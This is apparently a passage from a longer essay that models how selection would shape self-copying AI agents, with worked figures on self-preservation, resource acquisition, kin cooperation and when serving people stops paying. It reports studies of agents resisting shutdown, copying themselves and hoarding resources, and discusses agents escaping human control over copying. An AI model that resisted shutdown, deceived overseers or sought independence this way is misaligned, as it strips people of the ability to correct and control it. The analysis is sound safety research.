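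An ordinary business could automate most of the process by which an AI system earns money and copies itself, without anyone intending to release an autonomous agent. Suppose a company sells an AI agent's work at a profit, then rents more servers to run more agents. Setting up servers is tedious, so the company lets the agents do it, then lets them decide when demand justifies another copy. The owner still sets the budget and can close the business, but the agents now handle most of the process, and the company's profits determine how many agents it runs.

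These companies would also make it harder for agents without owners to earn money. If many companies sell the same kind of work, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of computing power. In the earlier example, a fall in daily income from $12 to $10.50 would reduce R from 1.2 to 0.3. An agent in hiding would probably have higher costs than a company with a bulk discount, so it could lose money at a price that was still profitable for the company. This competition would affect theft and fraud less, so criminal agents may be more likely than honest ones to reach an R above 1 first.

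An agent would also have to pay for human help. Suppose a partner takes half of the agent's $2 daily profit but doubles its expected life from 60 days to 120 by giving it a legal identity. R stays at 1.2, so the agent does equally well with or without the partner. If partners took less or protected agents for longer, agents that worked with people would multiply faster than those that didn't.

The partner's control depends on which step the agent can't do alone. If the partner must approve every new copy, they can refuse when the agent starts to behave badly, so the agent's reproduction still depends on a human's response to its behaviour. The partner has no such influence if they only opened an account a year ago and the agent has since changed the password.

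## Which dispositions spread when copying depends on the agent's own conduct

Once an agent has changed the password, its former partner can no longer stop it from making another copy. The number of copies it leaves then depends on its own conduct, such as how it earns money, whether it lets people switch it off and how it treats its customers. Acquiring resources and spending them on copies increase that number in almost any environment, but avoiding shutdown and mistreating people increase it only in some, because customers, hosts and other agents can respond.

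The invented agent from the earlier break-even example makes these dispositions easier to compare. It earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run, lasts 60 days on average and pays $100 for each copy, so its reproduction number, R, is 1.2.

### Acquiring resources

If the agent looks harder for work and earns $13 a day, its R rises to 1.8. Hendrycks expects many AI lineages to develop power-seeking independently, as many groups of animals developed eyes.

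How the agent gets the extra dollar also matters. If it sends spam, and complaints shorten its expected life to 30 days, R falls to 0.9. Selection would therefore favour ways of acquiring resources that hosts and customers tolerate or don't notice. Hoarding alone doesn't help either, since money left in an account when the agent shuts down may go unspent.

### Avoiding shutdown

An agent that lasts longer has more time to pay for copies. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that a company has built into its daily operations, and expects people to leave the second one running. An agent could therefore last longer without escaping, either by making its operator depend on it or by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it unreliable.

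Self-preservation spreads only if the extra time it gives the agent is worth more than it costs. If backup servers extended the agent's life from 60 days to 90 but cost $1 a day, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. His claim is therefore too strong when he writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition".

Some agents already protect themselves. *SurvAIval* (2026) varied eight pressures on tool-using agents, including the stakes and the agents' autonomy. When all eight were high, agents showed self-preservation in 30% of runs, and lowering autonomy alone reduced this by 8 percentage points. But they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. They mentioned their own fate in 10% of all runs and the task in 12%. Much of this behaviour may therefore not be about survival, though an agent's reason for protecting itself does not affect its fitness.

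### Spending income on copies

Suppose two agents each make a profit of $2 a day, but one spends half of it on astronomy. That agent's R is 0.6, so its lineage shrinks while the other's grows, even if nobody punishes the agent or knows how it spends its money.

Some spending on things other than copying pays for itself. If the agent spends $20 on better tools and they raise its income to $13 a day, it saves $160 over its life and R rises to 1.6. Reserves might also help if income has long gaps, though cautious lineages had no such advantage in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation. Extra copies are also a bad investment if there are too few customers to support them.

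Selection works against spending that never leads to more copies, and such spending may include most of what people consider worthwhile. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explores scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being we care about. This could happen if a population spent money only on growth.

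### Helping its own lineage

An agent can also increase the number of copies of its own type by helping its relatives. Biologists call this *kin selection*, and its basic condition is Hamilton's rule:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable trait. It is about a half for full siblings in most animals, so the recipient has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Between exact copies of an agent it can be close to 1, so almost any net gain is enough.

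Lineages whose members pool money would outgrow those whose members don't, because pooling protects savings that an agent would otherwise lose at shutdown. Helping agents at random wouldn't give a lineage this advantage, because the help would reach rivals as often as relatives. Even helping relatives achieves little if they then compete with each other. If ten copies of a translation agent already serve every customer, rescuing an eleventh just takes work from the other ten.

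Kin selection can even favour accepting shutdown. Suppose a newer version of the agent would earn a profit of $3 a day on the same server, instead of $2, and costs $20 to install. Over 60 days, the lineage would save $160 with the new version and $120 with the old one. With the extra savings, a lineage whose older members accept shutdown would leave more copies.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes evolutionary pressures on emulations, programs that closely imitate human brains, to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, adds that members could agree to be deleted after a limited time. In a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to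 intelligent programs in general and compared the groups to social insects and multicellular life.

Acceptance of shutdown is hard to interpret because a lineage might let its own successors replace it but resist replacement by a competitor's system, much as some of Hao and Ho's trained models did.

### Restraint toward people

If the agent can earn an extra $1 a day by cheating customers, its daily profit rises from $2 to $3. It then leaves more copies than an honest agent if it lasts more than 40 days on average. An honest agent would leave more copies only if customers, hosts and the police cut the cheating agent's expected life by more than a third.

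Restraint does better if reproduction depends on being chosen. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which language-model agents could attack one another. When they had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even under moderate pressure. In another version, where every agent survived but not all found mates, there were no attacks. This shows that the same kind of model can be violent in one environment and peaceful in another. But the agents were reacting to their situation, so it doesn't show which variants would spread over many generations.

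Agents that live on hijacked devices might show a different kind of restraint. A worm that uses all of a device's computing power is easier to notice than one that uses a tenth of it, so selection could favour the one that uses less. The device's owner would benefit a little, but only because the worm was avoiding detection. If owners stopped checking their devices, the advantage of restraint would disappear.

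### The objection that cooperation also evolves

Animals often help one another, so perhaps AI lineages that cooperated with people would do better than selfish ones. Cooperation can evolve through *direct reciprocity*, where individuals help those who are likely to return the favour, or *indirect reciprocity*, where a good reputation attracts help from others. Both can benefit an individual that cares only about itself.

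Hendrycks accepts this but thinks reciprocity between people and AI would last only while people had something to offer. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them. But for now, people can offer AI systems a great deal, including electricity, chips and legal identities.

For example, suppose a human partner doubles the agent's expected life to 120 days in return for a quarter of its profit. R rises from 1.2 to 1.8. An agent that robbed the partner on the first day and then worked alone would have to steal more than $60 to do better. The partner could therefore make betrayal unprofitable by never trusting the agent with that much money.

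Kin selection could make AI systems very cooperative with one another but not with people. Hendrycks points out that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that AI systems would be far more closely related to one another than to us.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) found in *Tapes Together Strong* that restraint can also evolve without memory or kinship. They started with 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes each and paired them up in every round. A program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. Each program received 24 units of energy a round and spent one on each instruction. The program with more energy in each pair tended to run faster. Programs could also steal energy, but a fifth of what they took disappeared.

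Copying takes as few as 11 instructions, so two honest programs could each finish a round with 13 units of energy to spare. If a theft took 10 units, a thief with an honest partner would end with 21 and the partner with 3, while two thieves would end with 11 each. Stealing leaves a program with more energy in any single round, yet the programs evolved to do little of it. Thieves used up energy they needed for copying, while honest programs built up reserves and could sometimes overwrite a thief before it finished. In tests with different theft sizes, thieves still made up between about 8% and 31% of the population on average.

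The honest programs still reproduced by erasing their partners, so "cooperation" here means only that they didn't waste the energy that future copying depended on. By analogy, AI lineages might evolve to protect the power stations and chip factories they need, but not necessarily the people who own them.

A lineage can also benefit everyone and still shrink as a share of the population. Suppose two lineages start at the same size with a fitness of 1.10. One of them gives up 0.05 of its fitness to help people keep the electricity grid stable, and the better grid adds 0.20 to the fitness of both. The helpful lineage then has a fitness of 1.25 and the other 1.30. Both are better off, but the helpful lineage's share falls from 50% to 49% in one generation. Lo and Zhao prove that in their model, selection never favours serving people if people's help reaches both kinds of system equally.

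People can change this by rewarding the systems that serve them. In Lo and Zhao's model, people reward a serving system with probability q and a self-directed one with probability 1 − q, so q is their *targeting accuracy*. The reward adds a proportion B to a system's normal number of offspring, and serving people costs a proportion c. Selection favours full service if:

(2q − 1) × B ≥ c

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2q − 1 in place of relatedness, where q is the accuracy of the rewards. If serving people reduces a system's offspring by 10%, perfectly targeted rewards need to add 10%. At 80% accuracy they must add about 17%, and at 55% accuracy they must add 100%. At 50%, no reward of this kind is large enough. So cooperation with people can evolve, but it depends on people knowing which systems have helped them.

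### Where values come from

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that values began with the need of living things to maintain themselves. Natural selection eliminated organisms that did this badly. The survivors have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen thinks even people's sense of beauty and fairness partly comes from such old instincts.

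People have selected language models for usefulness, and Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, a model would stop without trying to restore it. Models do absorb human values, because they learn from texts that mostly express views readers would accept, and developers then train them on people's reactions to their answers. He calls these values "acquired preferences", in contrast to the inherent values of living things. He expects present models to be too eager to please rather than domineering, and he rejects the idea that almost any goal would lead an intelligent system to seek power.

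His reassurance doesn't extend to AI agents that reproduce independently. If selection favoured agents that could grow and copy themselves without people, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Agents that needed electricity to make copies might compete with people for it. If the copies also varied, selection could favour whichever agents spread fastest, and the result would be like an intelligent, adaptable computer virus.

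Heylighen's warning about future agents is more convincing than his account of present ones. People write a great deal about wanting to stay alive, so a model that absorbs human values from text could absorb that desire too. Some of the agents in *SurvAIval* resisted being stopped, and some of the Fudan systems copied themselves when they learned of a planned shutdown. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* reports that its agents hoarded resources and reproduced strategically without instructions on how to behave, and compares their training data to "genetic memory". If that is right, evolution could build a survival drive from tendencies that models had already learned from people.

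### When people control only some of the copying

People and agents may also share control over copying. A company could approve most new agents but let existing agents launch more whenever their profits covered the cost.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how selection might work in such a mixed case. Let a be the share of copies that depends on the agents' own conduct, with people choosing the rest. Suppose self-preservation changes the number of copies of the first kind by a proportion sA and the number people choose by a proportion sH. Its overall selection coefficient is:

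s = a × sA + (1 − a) × sH

Suppose self-preserving agents make 10% more copies by their own efforts, but people choose them 2% less often, so sA = +0.10 and sH = −0.02. If an ordinary lineage gets 20 copies through its own conduct and 80 from people, a self-preserving lineage of the same size gets 22 and 78.4, for a total of 100.4 instead of 100. Its share slowly grows even though people still control about four fifths of the copying.

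The two effects cancel when a = −sH / (sA − sH) = 0.02/0.12, or one sixth. Self-preservation spreads when a is above this threshold. The table shows how the threshold changes if the effects change.

| Situation | sA | sH | Self-preservation spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +0.10 | −0.02 | a is above 17% |
| People detect it five times as often | +0.10 | −0.10 | a is above 50% |
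| Backups cost more | +0.05 | −0.02 | a is above 29% |
| People never notice it | +0.10 | 0 | a is above 0% |
| People reward a trait that comes with it | +0.10 | +0.01 | always |
| Customers avoid agents they can't switch off | −0.01 | −0.02 | never |

Better detection helps a lot in this example, and so does giving customers a reason to prefer agents they can switch off. Retraining would also help. If developers used it in each generation to remove the disposition from 2% of the copies that had it, a rare self-preserving lineage would become more common only if a was above about one third.

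Selection would be very weak if a were just above one sixth. Self-preservation would take about 1,150 generations to spread from 1% of agents to half of them if a were 20%, and about 117 if a were 50%.

The spread of some dispositions could also raise the share a. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. If deceptive lineages used that leverage to get permission to launch their own copies, a would rise as those lineages spread, and selection for deception could become stronger.

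Requiring human approval for every copy might not prevent this. The formula assumes that some copies depend on the agent and others on people. If every copy needed both the agent's money and a person's approval, the two effects would multiply. A self-preserving agent could afford 10% more copies and people would approve 2% fewer, so it would still make about 7.8% more copies than an ordinary agent. To cancel its advantage, people would have to approve about 9% fewer, which would require them to notice the disposition more often.

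## Whether final goals are selected or only behaviour

People who approve copies can watch for self-preservation because it affects what an agent does, but an agent's final goal may never become visible. If a patient, capable agent would gather resources and protect itself whatever it ultimately wanted, agents with very different goals would behave alike and leave equally many copies. Selection might therefore not favour one final goal over another, even under autonomous copying.

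### The case for neutrality

The idea that different goals lead to similar behaviour comes largely from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though it doesn't value survival or wealth for its own sake.

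The *orthogonality thesis* in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The paper's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival, because these help with so many final goals. An AI that counts sand and one that calculates digits of pi would both want more computers.

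Final goals would be neutral only if four further things were true of the agents:

- They have goals that reach far into the future.
- Nothing else they want stops them from pursuing resources and survival.
- They can put off the goal itself until growth ends.
- Storing an unused goal costs them almost nothing.

The point about storage is easy to accept, because a goal written out in 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, while the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up about 60 gigabytes, ten million times as much. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the goal.

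### Postponing a goal

Suppose two agents have the same skill, start with the same number of computers and both want to map the stars. One reinvests all its income and postpones astronomy until growth ends. The other spends 2% of its income on astronomy in every generation. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the second lineage shrinks by 2% relative to the first each generation. After 100 generations, it is about 13% as large (0.98^100).

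| Share of income spent on the goal | Relative size after 10 generations | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |

Both agents have the same final goal, so selection acts only on when they pursue it. The patient one ends up with about 7.5 times as much to spend on astronomy. Until it starts spending on astronomy, it behaves just like an agent that only wants to copy itself.

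Shulman made this argument about space colonisation in 2012. He imagined one civilisation, the Eudaimonians, that wants to fill star systems with happy people, and another, the Locusts, that wants only to expand. The Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy people only after reaching the last galaxies. He suggested that the extra instructions might slow their probes by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

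His argument works because growth in space eventually ends. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, and the distances between stars make settled systems easier to defend, so a civilisation can eventually stop racing to expand and use its resources for other things. An agent that rents servers may never reach that point. Leases expire and chips wear out, so it has to keep earning even in a market that has stopped growing.

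The agent from the break-even example shows the difficulty. Suppose competition has pushed its income down to $11.67 a day, where its reproduction number, R, is exactly 1. Spending 2% of its income on astronomy would now take about 14% of its profit and reduce R to 0.86. Its lineage would shrink to about 12% of its original size in 14 generations. The agent would do better to wait another year, but it would then face the same choice.

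### Competition and costly values

In his 2004 essay on human evolution, Bostrom describes a similar problem for minds uploaded to computers. Some would hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, while others would keep doing their own, like people who enjoy growing their own vegetables. These hobbyists would be less efficient, and the others would gradually outcompete them.

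Losing out can mean dying out or making up a smaller share of a growing population. If the patient astronomer's lineage grows by 10% a generation, it becomes about 13,800 times its original size in 100 generations, while the other lineage still grows about 1,800-fold. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the resources that the fitter agents take could have gone to something worthwhile.

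Some values might benefit an AI lineage enough to make up for the resources they use. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it, and humour or art might demonstrate an AI lineage's abilities in the same way. Bostrom doubts this would protect such values, since an auditor could check an agent's abilities using fewer resources. He also expects that groups able to foresee defeat might devote fewer resources to what they value before they start losing. Their values could then survive without affecting their behaviour.

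In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models such competition among colonists spreading from star to star. He assumes that their values vary or can change, that colonies act independently and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. Eventually, only lineages that move at the highest sustainable average speed remain at the frontier. On average, just one of the probes that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. A colony that diverted 2% of its resources to other uses would average at most 0.98 successors, so its lineage would have to fall back from the frontier or die out.

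This kind of selection needs many generations. *Space races* points out that settlement by long jumps involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. AI agents are probably closer to the many-generation case in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), because 100 generations of 60 days each would take only about 16 years. According to Hanson, the mix of personalities on a frontier also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If every lineage agreed to spend 2% of its resources on astronomy and did so, the spending would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

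### Whether agents would have long-term goals

Boudry finds the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". He thinks a desire to survive has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that people use the word "goal" both for animal drives, which apply in every situation and come with a deep impulse to stay alive, and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which do nothing until asked.

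This describes many current agents quite well. An agent that fixes a software bug may have no goal left afterwards. Agents can now work on much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, but finishing a long task doesn't require a goal that outlasts it.

If Boudry is right, however, final goals are less likely to be neutral. Only the few agents with lasting goals would have a reason to gather resources and copy themselves. Selection would then favour having a lasting goal, even if it didn't matter which one.

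Selection might also favour wanting copies for their own sake. Bostrom notes that people who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks whenever they could, but most people don't. Evolution gave us desires for things like sex and child-rearing, which led to more children in the past than they do now. He expects that if technology stopped changing, people would evolve preferences better suited to modern conditions, perhaps including a direct desire for descendants.

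A perfect planner wouldn't need a desire to copy itself, because it would make copies whenever that served its goal. A less capable agent might miss some of those opportunities. One that wanted copies for their own sake would miss fewer, but it might also make copies that it lacked the resources to run. Final goals therefore matter more when agents plan badly, as the first autonomous agents may.

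### Whether agents would act on them

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will pursue. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that the usual arguments for instrumental convergence don't show that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

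That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks almost every capable AI will seize power. But it also weakens the case for neutrality, because the more an agent's other values restrain it, the more they affect its fitness. An unwillingness to rob banks can change how many copies an agent leaves, just as honesty toward customers did in the earlier example.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a formal study of instrumental convergence, finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased toward certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their desires. Even with this bias, some goals can still lead to such choices more often than others.

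Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea of power as a convergent goal, but that it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent that wants to run experiments might choose a laboratory over a large audience, while one that wants to change public opinion might choose the audience. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that makes a profit of $2 a day is far from having such power, so its final goal could affect its behaviour quite a lot.

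### Patience, risk and shared losses

Agents that all want resources can still differ in how patient their goals make them. In Hanson's model, selection leaves colonists with "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the expansion. An agent that wants to prove a theorem by the end of the year would have little reason to spend resources on copies that only become useful the year after.

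Goals also affect how much risk an agent will accept. Suppose a safe investment grows by 10% a generation, while a gamble multiplies the money by either 1.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. A large lineage whose members gamble independently grows by about 15% a generation and overtakes a cautious one. If the gamblers all bet on the same event, their long-run growth is only about 9.5% a generation, slightly less than the cautious lineage's. An agent whose final goal is to protect an irreplaceable archive might refuse both kinds of gamble.

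Hanson expects selection to make colonists nearly indifferent to risk when the dangers to widely separated probes are independent. He is less confident about dangers that affect a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst. For AI agents, a security update that shut down every copy on the same day would be a danger of this kind.

Differences in goals might not matter if agents could copy one another's plans. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses the idea that people with AI systems on their side could use any strategy open to an AI with conflicting goals, and gain similar influence for similar resources. If so, people who started with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. Christiano grants that people who care less about the long term might lose some influence, but treats this as a one-time loss.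 That seems right if they set aside a fixed sum for the present, but the loss keeps growing if they spend 2% of their income in every generation, as the impatient astronomer does.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which a difference in values decides the outcome. Each player gets 3 points for winning and nothing if both lose. If the other player wins, A gets 2 points and B gets none.

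Player A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning; otherwise both players lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 points on average and passing is worth 1.5. A therefore surrenders, which is worth 2 points to A, compared with an average of 1.8 for pressing and 1.2 for passing.

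Letting B go first doesn't help A, because B would press the button immediately and A would still have no chance of winning. The players have the same options and reason equally well, but A would rather see B win than risk a disaster for both. An AI lineage that cared about keeping the electricity grid working could lose in the same way to one willing to threaten the grid.

### Goals that limit copying

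Some goals prevent growth directly. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. It also suggests that a weaker AI might destroy itself so that a stronger one with the same goal could take over. The weaker agent's lineage would then end but its goal would survive, so counting copies of an agent can give a different result from counting copies of its goal.

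It also matters whether a goal refers to the agent itself. Copies would help an agent that wants more stars mapped, but would compete with one that wants to own the world's best telescope. Even agents that share a goal might not treat copies as perfect substitutes for themselves. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that they would usually protect themselves, because they would be more certain of their own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

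Other agents may also respond to a final goal if they can inspect it. Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it with better deals. Omohundro describes an agent that acquires a real desire for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. In both cases, the final goal affects fitness by changing what others do.

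### Which values stay exposed

Selection has the least effect on goals about what should happen after the competition ends. Agents can pursue any such goal by growing first and acting on it later, and storing it takes almost no space. These goals may still become more or less common through luck or copying errors, unless agents protect them from change.

Selection can still act on values that affect what an agent does while it is growing, such as honesty toward customers, reluctance to risk a shared disaster, limits on its own size and any wish to enjoy its income now. An agent can't make up for cheating people today by being honest once it has enough computers.

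Selection would act against some kinds of concern for people more than others. An agent that wants a flourishing human civilisation a thousand years from now might grow first and build that civilisation later, even if it took today's farmland for data centres and had to recreate humanity afterward. An agent that cares about the people alive today would have to leave them food, land and electricity while it grew. If that cost 2% of its income in every generation and nobody repaid it, its lineage would fall behind as quickly as the impatient astronomer's.

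## How independence from humans removes the reward for serving them

An agent that spends 2% of its income on people falls behind its rivals only if it gets nothing in return. It might well get something, since people already choose which AI systems to buy, repair and recommend. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in April 2023 in "Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?", a response to Hendrycks on the blog *Marginal Revolution*. Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so strong, and asked for an actual model of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists routinely build.

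Cowen wanted the model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. The second is that people can offer AIs contracts that discourage shirking, and stop investing in any that shirk completely. He added that both might hold only for a while.

Lo and Zhao's November 2026 paper comes close to what Cowen asked for, though they don't cite him. In their model, people's responses affect which AI systems multiply, and the systems can gradually stop depending on people.

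### Serving people as insurance

Lo and Zhao begin with Butler's suggestion that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us, as we depend on the lower animals. The comparison isn't very comforting. People depend on hens for eggs, but a farmer gains little by being kind, because hens can't save their eggs for kind farmers.

Unlike hens, people can save their help for those who serve them, and that help matters most after a shared failure. Instances of one lineage often use the same weights and data centres, so a bad update, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. Somebody then has to bring them back. Five quantities describe the situation:

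- p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation.
- c is the cost of serving people, as a fraction of the copies an instance could otherwise make in a normal generation.
- s is targeting accuracy (q in the earlier formula, and not the selection coefficient here). People help an instance that has served them with probability s and one that hasn't with probability 1 − s.
- hH is human restoration capacity, the number of copies an instance gets after a failure if people help it.
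- hA is autonomous restoration capacity, the number it gets after a failure without anyone's help.

If m is the number of copies that a self-directed instance makes in a normal generation, the average results are:

| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instance that serves people | m(1 − c) | s × hH + hA |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) × hH + hA |

For example, let p be 0.02, so that a failure occurs about once in 50 generations, and let c be 0.10 and m be 1.5. People help only the instances that served them (s = 1), and each of these continues as one copy (hH = 1). The lineage can't restore anything itself (hA = 0).

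| Share of instances that serve people | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Simple average | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The lineage that never serves people has the highest simple average growth, but the first failure wipes it out. The mixed lineage gives up 2% of its normal growth, like an insurance premium, and keeps a fifth of its instances when a failure occurs. No instance has to want insurance or know that it exists, because lineages with the right mixture end up larger anyway.

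Long-run growth here is a geometric mean, as in Harris's lineage exponent. Biologists call a strategy *bet-hedging* when it raises the geometric mean while lowering the simple average, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. Lo and Zhao extend a model that Brennan and Lo (2012) used in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* to study how selection shapes choices between two actions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* connects the same mathematics to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet when winnings compound.

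The geometric mean is a less reliable guide for small lineages. If each of five instances has a 20% chance of serving people, there is a 33% chance that none is doing so when a failure comes. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a model in which two types' odds of taking over a population reverse at a population size of about 100, when their geometric means differ by only about 0.01.

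### The share that selection favours

The *aligned share* is the proportion of a lineage's instances that serve people. If people restore systems after failures but don't reward them in normal times, the aligned share with the highest long-run growth is:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above 0.5. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Lo and Zhao call p/c the *hedge*. It is larger when failures are common and service takes few resources. The next term is *leakage*, the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The last is *substitution*, the lineage's ability to restore itself instead of relying on people.

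With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the hedge is 0.20, so restoration alone can never sustain an aligned share above 20%. Leakage and substitution reduce it quickly:

| hA/hH | s = 1 | s = 0.95 | s = 0.90 | s = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once hA/hH reaches about 0.20, selection favours lineages that provide no service to people, however accurately people target their help. A lineage can therefore still be far from fully independent when serving people stops helping it reproduce.

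For example, suppose a completely self-directed lineage has hA at 0.204 and hH at 1. If 1% of its instances began to serve people, normal growth would fall by 0.1%. After a failure, the lineage would have 0.214 copies per instance instead of 0.204, or about 5% more. Normal generations are 49 times as common as failures, so the loss and the gain cancel. If the lineage had any more restoration capacity of its own, it would do better to serve nobody.

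Accuracy matters just as much. Even a lineage with no restoration capacity of its own serves people only if the accuracy, s, is above about 0.855. If an agency helps 95% of the systems it judges to be serving people and 5% of the others, but misjudges one system in ten, its overall accuracy is 0.86. That supports an aligned share of about 1%.

More reliable AI would also weaken the incentive. If engineers cut the chance of a shared failure from 0.02 to 0.01, the largest possible share would fall from 20% to 10%, and a lineage would need only half as much autonomous capacity to stop serving people.

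### Instances that act alike

This kind of insurance works only if instances in the same lineage make different choices. If they all serve people in one generation and all stop in the next, the lineage is either fully protected or unprotected when a failure occurs.

Lo and Zhao analyse this case in an appendix and find that selection then favours either full service or none. With p and c unchanged, their formula implies that full service loses once hA/hH is above about 0.006, even with perfect targeting, compared with 0.20 for independent instances. The minimum targeting accuracy rises from 85.5% to 99.4%.

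Real agents fall between these extremes. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions often behave alike, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. So the limit of 0.20 is probably too generous for many real lineages.

### Buying independence

A lineage may have to pay for its restoration capacity, for instance by renting backup servers. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can use part of its normal output to serve people, maintain its own backups, or both. Either use slows growth now and improves survival after a failure, so selection favours whichever provides more restoration for the same amount of output.

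Service yields (2s − 1) × hH/c units of restoration per unit of output. With perfect targeting (s = 1), hH = 1 and c = 0.10, service yields 10 units. If backups yield 9.9 units, selection favours an aligned share of 20% and no backups. If better technology raises their yield to 10.1, selection favours backups and an aligned share of zero.

The lineage spends 2% of its output on protection in both cases, and only the source of that protection changes. Tracking the aligned share alone would give no warning of the switch, because the favoured share stays at 20% until it falls to zero. In practice the change would probably be less sudden, since the same protection would take more output from some lineages than from others, and selection takes time. People could also delay it by improving their targeting or offering more help, both of which would make serving them more worthwhile.

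Bacteria have gone through something similar. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) combined two strains of *E. coli* that each needed an amino acid the other made. They exposed 96 of these populations to harmful levels of salt or a toxic chemical. In the 78 that recovered, only one strain was left, and it had evolved to grow without its partner's amino acid.

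When the researchers supplied the missing amino acids themselves, each strain could survive the same stress alone. The danger came from relying on a partner that was also under stress. This matters for the insurance argument because a long power cut would harm people and AI systems together, leaving people least able to help when the systems most needed it. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, a failure doesn't reduce people's ability to restore systems. If it did, lineages would have even more reason to build their own backups.

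### Too many systems to rescue

AI systems can also become less dependent on people even if their own abilities don't improve. If engineers and spare servers can restore only a limited number of instances, human capacity per instance, hH, falls as the AI population grows, and the ratio hA/hH rises.

Suppose people can make 1,000 copies after a failure, enough for one per instance in a population of 1,000, so hH is 1. The lineage can restore 1% of its instances itself, so hA is 0.01. With perfect targeting and the same p and c, selection favours an aligned share of 19%. If the population is 10,000 and human capacity is unchanged, hH is 0.1 and the favoured share is 10%. The favoured share is zero above about 20,400 instances.

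Whether service disappears for good depends on whether the population could keep growing with no human help. Lo and Zhao show that it could if

p × log(hA) + (1 − p) × log(m) > 0

With m = 1.5, the lineage in the example easily meets this condition. It would grow by about 36% a generation on average even if people never restored anything. A lineage that didn't meet the condition would shrink after failures, and serving people could become worthwhile again while its numbers were low.

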